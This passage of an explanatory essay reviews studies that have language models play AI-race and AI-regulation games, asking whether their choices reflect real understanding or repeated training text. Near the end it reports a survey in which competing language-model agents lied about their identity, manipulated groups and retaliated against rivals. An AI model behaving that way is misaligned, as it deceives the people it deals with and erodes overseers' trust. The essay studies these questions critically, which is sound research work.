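Qwen could repeat the rules but could seldom use them to follow a race. To choose well, a player has to track how often it has played Unsafe, work out the resulting risk of a setback, and weigh that risk against the prize. A player that can't do this may still produce a believable series of moves.

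The researchers then presented the game through different stories, keeping the payoffs identical and replacing "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q. When P meant Safe, the choice of story changed the model's play, in one case by 34 percentage points compared with a version that had no story, but the story made no difference when Q meant Safe.

The meaning of the letters alternated from one repetition to the next, so other differences between repetitions could have contributed to this result. Qwen also failed the comprehension test for this version, updating the state correctly only 12.5% of the time. Its moves are therefore evidence of unstable output, but not of a change in strategy.

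Qwen was not one of the seven models that Pham and colleagues compared with people. Larger models may understand the game much better, but the paper reports no equivalent test for them. We therefore don't know whether GPT-5-nano's cautious play or the Gemini models' bold play came from understanding the race. The researchers rightly argue for checking comprehension before interpreting behaviour, which still needs to be done for the seven models.

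### Developers, regulators and users

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had language models play three roles: a user who decides whether to adopt an AI product, a developer who decides whether to make it safe, and a regulator who decides whether to enforce the rules. All three players were GPT-4o in some games and Mistral Large in others.

The developer gets 4 points if the user adopts the product. It loses 0.5 points if it makes the product safe, or 1.5 if it leaves the product unsafe and the regulator is strict. When the user adopts the product, the developer therefore keeps 3.5 points by being safe, 4 by being unsafe under a lenient regulator, and 2.5 by being unsafe under a strict one. The regulator also gets 4 points when the user adopts the product, but loses points for being strict. Under conditional trust, as the paper defines it, users adopt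 the product only if the regulator is strict. When the regulator loses 0.5 points for strictness, this should encourage it to be strict, because a strict regulator with a safe developer keeps 3.5 points and a lenient one gets nothing.

In one-round games, conditional trust made GPT-4o's players more trusting and more compliant, but it made Mistral Large's players distrustful, unsafe and lenient, even when the cost of enforcement was low. In ten-round games, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative but became less so, while Mistral Large's cooperation fell and then recovered.

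Buscemi and colleagues still draw lessons for policy, such as keeping regulatory costs manageable, but warn that choosing a different language model can affect the results as much as choosing a different population of people. Governments should not use a policy lesson that reverses between GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Each game also had only one developer, so the results can't show how competition affects safety. Balabanova and colleagues used the same two language models in their game with commentators, which also had one developer at a time.

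### Cheap pilots or repeated text

The best reasons to use language models as players are that they are faster and cheaper than people. The human experiment took over a year to collect 340 complete records, while a researcher can quickly run hundreds of races between language models and change the rules between batches. Running these races as a pilot can reveal confusing instructions or a strategy that the designer overlooked.

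Other experiments give some grounds for optimism. Reviewing earlier work, Pham and colleagues report that Aher, Arriaga and Kalai used language models to repeat four studies of people and reproduced the general findings of three. In the fourth, the models were unrealistically accurate. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that simulated markets reproduced broad differences between experimental conditions, but the models' strategies varied less than people's, a weakness the race results share.

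A pilot can mislead researchers about the size of an effect, though. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% cut Gemini-3-Flash's Unsafe play by 18 percentage points. Individual people's rates of Unsafe play typically differed from the average by about 22 points, so a researcher expecting an effect as large as Gemini's would plan for only about 23 people per treatment. Detecting a 5-point difference would require about 300 per treatment. The human experiment found a difference of less than 1 point, which a researcher using the smaller sample could not have distinguished from a moderate effect.

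The main objection is that a language model may repeat what it has read about a situation instead of responding to the payoffs. Its training text probably includes descriptions of prisoner's dilemmas, arguments about AI races and statements by the companies themselves. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's choices reflected both the payoffs and what it had learned about real users, regulators and developers. They present this as a hypothesis, and their experiment does not test it.

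Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't make the output useful evidence about companies. If a model plays a reckless developer because its training data contained many predictions of a reckless race, its behaviour adds nothing to those predictions. Running it 10,000 times would only give a more precise measure of its tendency to repeat them. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the prompt heavily influences simulated social behaviour, and that checking whether this behaviour is realistic remains a challenge.

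A researcher could test for repetition by exchanging the payoffs while keeping the words. "Unsafe" would become the slow option that adds no risk, and "Safe" the fast option that adds risk. A player that responds to the payoffs rather than the familiar words should swap its choices. Pham and colleagues cite evidence that models' performance falls when researchers replace familiar rules with unfamiliar ones, so a failure to swap could also come from confusion. The comprehension test would therefore have to use the exchanged rules too.

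### When AI systems make the decisions

Language models' choices would be direct evidence if AI systems made the decisions that race models describe. For example, a developer might let an AI system decide how long to test a new model or when to start the next training run. Researchers would then be studying the decision-maker itself, so its resemblance to a human executive would no longer matter. Buscemi and colleagues considered a similar situation when they asked how AI agents would respond if companies used them to help draft governance guidelines.

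Competition between such systems could create new risks. The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) describes experiments in which competing language-model agents lied about their identity, manipulated groups and retaliated against rivals. Most of these experiments were games or simulations, and an agent that lies in a game whose rules reward lying may not lie to a company's safety board.

A direct test would need to use the same model, instructions, tools and information as the company. The results with cautious and bold executives suggest that the instructions would matter a great deal. If a company told its system to protect its lead, a reckless decision might reflect the company's priorities more than the model's own tendencies.

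The test would also need different models to race one another, since competing developers would probably rely on their own systems. Seven models form 21 mixed pairs, and running each pair ten times at each of the three risk levels would take 630 races, three times as many as the seven models played against themselves. These races could show whether Claude Opus 5 stays Safe at high risk against a Gemini model that plays Unsafe more than half the time.
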